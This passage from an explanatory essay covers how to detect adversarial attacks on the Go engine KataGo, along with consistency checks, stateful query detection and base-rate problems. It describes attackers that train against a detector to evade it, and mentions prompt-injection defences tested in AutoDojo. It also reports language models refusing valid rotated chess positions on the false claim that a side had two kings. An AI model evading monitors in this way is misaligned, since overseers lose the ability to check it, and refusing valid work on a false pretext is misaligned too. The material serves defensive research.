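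Wang and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't work for flaws that nobody knows about. The passing patch stopped the passing attack completely, and the next adversary used rings. A ring rule would miss the two-stone gift and the adversary's earlier captures of large groups that weren't rings. It also wouldn't help in a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand, where Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining two of them whenever White plays in between. Most beginners could follow that plan, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the time as Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to answer correctly many times in a row.

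### A probe on the network's internal values

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as its input. For KataGo, it could use the average of each of the 256 channels at layer 26, where a few channels respond to closing a ring. If *z* is the list of averages, the probe's output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training on labelled boards sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the probe raises an alarm when *p* passes a threshold.

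Nobody appears to have published a probe like this for rings. Training one only to detect whether a board contains a ring would be pointless, because the program above already detects rings exactly. Labels that record whether the network's evaluation is wrong would be more useful. They could come from a stronger network trained on ring positions, or from playing the positions out with a lot of search.

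The only evidence that such a probe could work comes from the few pairs of boards that Wang and colleagues compared. The ring channels activated less strongly when the ring was alive, which is encouraging, because a useful probe has to tell doomed rings from safe ones. But if the channels mostly track who is ahead, the probe would repeat the network's mistake instead of detecting it. Training on ring positions also changes the channels, so each new network would probably need its own probe.

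### Changes that shouldn't matter

Consistency tests don't require anyone to know the right evaluation. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write such a test as

P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here P is a relation between two inputs, such as "one board is the mirror image of the other", and Q is the relation that must then hold between the correct outputs, such as "the evaluations are equal". If the model *f*'s outputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though we can't tell from the test which one.

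Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They used 400 steps of search for each evaluation.

| Change to the position | Positions | Evaluation moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
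| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to 0% after Black played the engine's recommended move. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues looked for positions that cause failures instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large failures.

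Language models do far worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2025 on chess positions without pawns and on the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Rotation doesn't change who is winning, yet the best model gave similar evaluations (within about three pawns) for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the worst for 1.6%. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 of those refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true.

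The rotated boards are equivalent as chess but look strange as text, because the White king usually ends up near Black's side of the board. The test may therefore measure how much the models depend on familiar notation. The positions were already odd before rotation, since Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then deleting the pawns, but the models did much better on them then.

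The same tests would probably miss the ring weakness. Rotating or reflecting the board leaves the ring intact, and KataGo by default averages its move predictions over rotated and reflected boards. If the network misjudges the ring in every orientation, its evaluations will be consistent but wrong. Checking the evaluation after KataGo's own recommended move wouldn't help much either, because the estimate typically stays above 99% until the ring can no longer be saved.

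The change has to break the ring without changing the result of the game. Wang and colleagues' board pairs and Wu's crosscut edits both do this, and many versions of KataGo's network fail the test badly. But people thought of these edits only because they already suspected rings, and a Go expert had to confirm that each edit left the result unchanged. A program could easily check that every group keeps its liberties, but it would be much harder to check their status.

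Passing one consistency test is also weak evidence of passing the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give consistent forecasts for an event and its opposite, the share of serious contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of serious disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Comparing shallow with deep search

Another check runs the engine twice on the same position, once with little search and once with a lot, and flags the position if the results differ sharply. Unlike the other checks, it also supplies a better move when it works.

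Wang and colleagues' tests of ten lost games suggest how often a longer search would notice the difference. KataGo found a winning move in none of the games with 1,600 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. In one game, the winning move was its first choice at 50,000 visits, but not at 100,000, and was again at 250,000. In six other positions, where the trap was only three moves deep, KataGo needed between 50,000 and 2.5 million visits.

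Comparing the engine's move at 1,600 visits with its move at 500,000 would have exposed most of these mistakes, at roughly 300 times the usual computation. Nobody has reported how often the two moves would also differ in ordinary fights, where more search often changes the preferred move.

Deep search can also agree with shallow search when both are wrong, as in the five positions where even a billion visits didn't help KataGo. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which deeper search made the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations much more consistent, though not necessarily correct.

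### Watching for repeated attempts

All the checks so far look at one position at a time. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) instead look for someone developing an attack. They studied online image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to send it thousands of slightly different images to find one that fools it.

For each user, the check stores recent images as lists of 256 numbers, which a separate network produces so that similar images get similar lists. It measures the average distance from each new image to the 50 most similar stored ones and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger the alarm.

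Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one set off an average of 288 alarms in 14,720 queries and the other 6,377 alarms in 325,200. Both rates are about one alarm per 51 queries, which is close to the maximum because the check needs 50 stored images and starts again after each alarm. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds of accounts for a single image. Chen and colleagues also tried disguising the queries by shifting, rotating or brightening the images, but every disguise still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

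*Blacklight* (2020) objects that the check flags only a small share of the attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with many accounts can keep going. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on how many attack queries such checks can detect at a given false-alarm rate.

A check for many similar games would not have detected the ring adversary, which trained against a copy of KataGo that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect attacks developed offline. A person who has learned the trick from game records doesn't need to experiment on the target either. Pelrine played only 15 normal games against the KGS bot, so a check that needed 50 similar games would not have raised an alarm.

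A server could use a lower limit and react after a player has captured, for example, two large rings. This would prevent later losses but not the first ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which the engine keeps updating while adversaries learn to exploit it, but they didn't try it.

### Most alarms would be false

Dangerous positions are rare in ordinary play, and this makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose 1 position in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous positions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented. In a million positions there are 100 dangerous ones, and the detector catches 90. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

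90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about 1 in 112. Catching every dangerous position would only raise this to 1%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

If an opponent sets the trap in every game, perhaps 1 position in 10 is dangerous, and 91% of the same detector's alarms are right. A detector tested on equal numbers of attack and normal positions will look much more reliable than it would be in everyday use, where attack positions are much rarer.

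The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to look at each one, false alarms on 1% of moves are far too many, since that means more than one per game. If an alarm only makes the engine use 100 times as much search on that move, the same rate roughly doubles the total computation, which is acceptable.

An engine that is far ahead could also play a safe move. Wang and colleagues noticed that a very early KataGo network, much weaker than later versions, began to lose less often to the adversary partway through the adversary's training. They think it escaped the traps without recognizing them, because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead. A defensive move gives up a few points, and KataGo is often ahead by dozens when the trap closes.

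Requiring several alarms in a row would remove some false alarms, but fewer than one might expect, because consecutive boards differ by only a stone or so and the cause of a false alarm on one move will often still be there on the next.

### An attacker who trains against the check

All of these figures assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. The ring adversary already runs KataGo's network inside its own search, and it could run a detector there too. If its training counted any game that set off the detector as a loss, it would learn to win without setting it off. If the detector flagged rings with fewer than eight liberties, for example, the adversary would look for doomed rings with more liberties, or for a trap without a ring.

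In image recognition, checks for altered images have often failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such checks and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish altered images weren't intrinsic to them. Many of the checks failed even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for this. Suppose a detector is reliable for all changes up to size ε, meaning that it classifies the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. We can then build a classifier that is right for all changes up to ε/2:

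1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives an answer, use it.
2. If it rejects the image, look for another image within ε/2 that it accepts, and use that answer.

The second step always finds an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the input. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer there must be correct. The search takes far too long to be practical, but in principle it turns a reliable detector into a reliable classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

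The theorem doesn't directly apply to rings. It assumes that all inputs within the distance have the same right answer, while in Go one stone can decide whether a large group lives. It also assumes that the attacker starts from a normal input and changes it slightly, whereas the adversary builds its position from an empty board. Detecting bad evaluations in Go could therefore be easier or harder than the theorem suggests.

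Recent work on language models supports the same conclusion as the older work on images. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against instructions hidden in the text that an AI agent reads. It searches for attacks that get past whichever defence is in place, so if someone retrains a detector on those attacks, it searches for new ones. The defences that held up best restrict where the values in an agent's actions may come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

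KataGo's passing patch is a defence of that second kind, since it forbids the losing move without checking for the trap. It permanently stopped that attack, but the attacker could still look for others.

### A fair test

A fair test would begin by fixing the detector, its threshold and the engine's response to an alarm, before anyone sees the test positions. It would then need positions that separate the things a detector might be reacting to:

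| Position | KataGo's evaluation | Should there be an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A doomed ring | Wrong | Yes |
| The same ring with enough liberties to win the race | Right | No |
| The doomed group with its ring broken by a crosscut | Right | No |
| A strange game without a trap | Right | No |

A rule that only finds rings would fail on the second row, and a measure of how unusual a position is overall would probably fail on the fourth. Each evaluation has to be confirmed for the network under test, because later networks evaluate many rings correctly.

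Some of the minimal pairs already exist. When Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, he spent hours writing contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties or false eyes. But a test would need new pairs, because KataGo has trained on his.

The strange games could come from beginners, or from programs that play along the edge or mirror KataGo's moves. The adversary is usually far behind when it springs the trap, so the comparison positions should match the attack positions in move number and score. Otherwise, a detector could do well just by picking out lopsided positions late in the game.

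The test also needs many safe positions. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent safe positions, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.009%, the rate at which half the alarms were right in the example above, would take more than 33,000 safe positions without a false alarm. These should come from different games, because positions from the same game are far from independent.

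An alarm should count only if it comes while the engine can still save the game. An engine that searches deeply typically has its last chance about eight moves before the capture, so an alarm two moves before the capture would usually be too late.

The last part of the test is to train new adversaries against the engine and its detector together. Old adversaries are a poor substitute because they specialise. After Wang and colleagues retuned their adversary to beat the May 2023 network, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. Tseng and colleagues' approach is a good one to follow, especially in starting from a snapshot taken before the adversary discovered rings. That leaves the adversary freer to find an attack that doesn't use rings, which matters most when the detector is built around them.

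Nobody appears to have run a test like this on a Go engine. It should measure the new adversaries' win rate for a given amount of training compute, with and without the detector, along with any loss of strength in normal games. The detector would be worth having if an attacker needed ten times the 293 V100 days of the most recent retuning to do as well against an engine that used it, even if the attacker still won.
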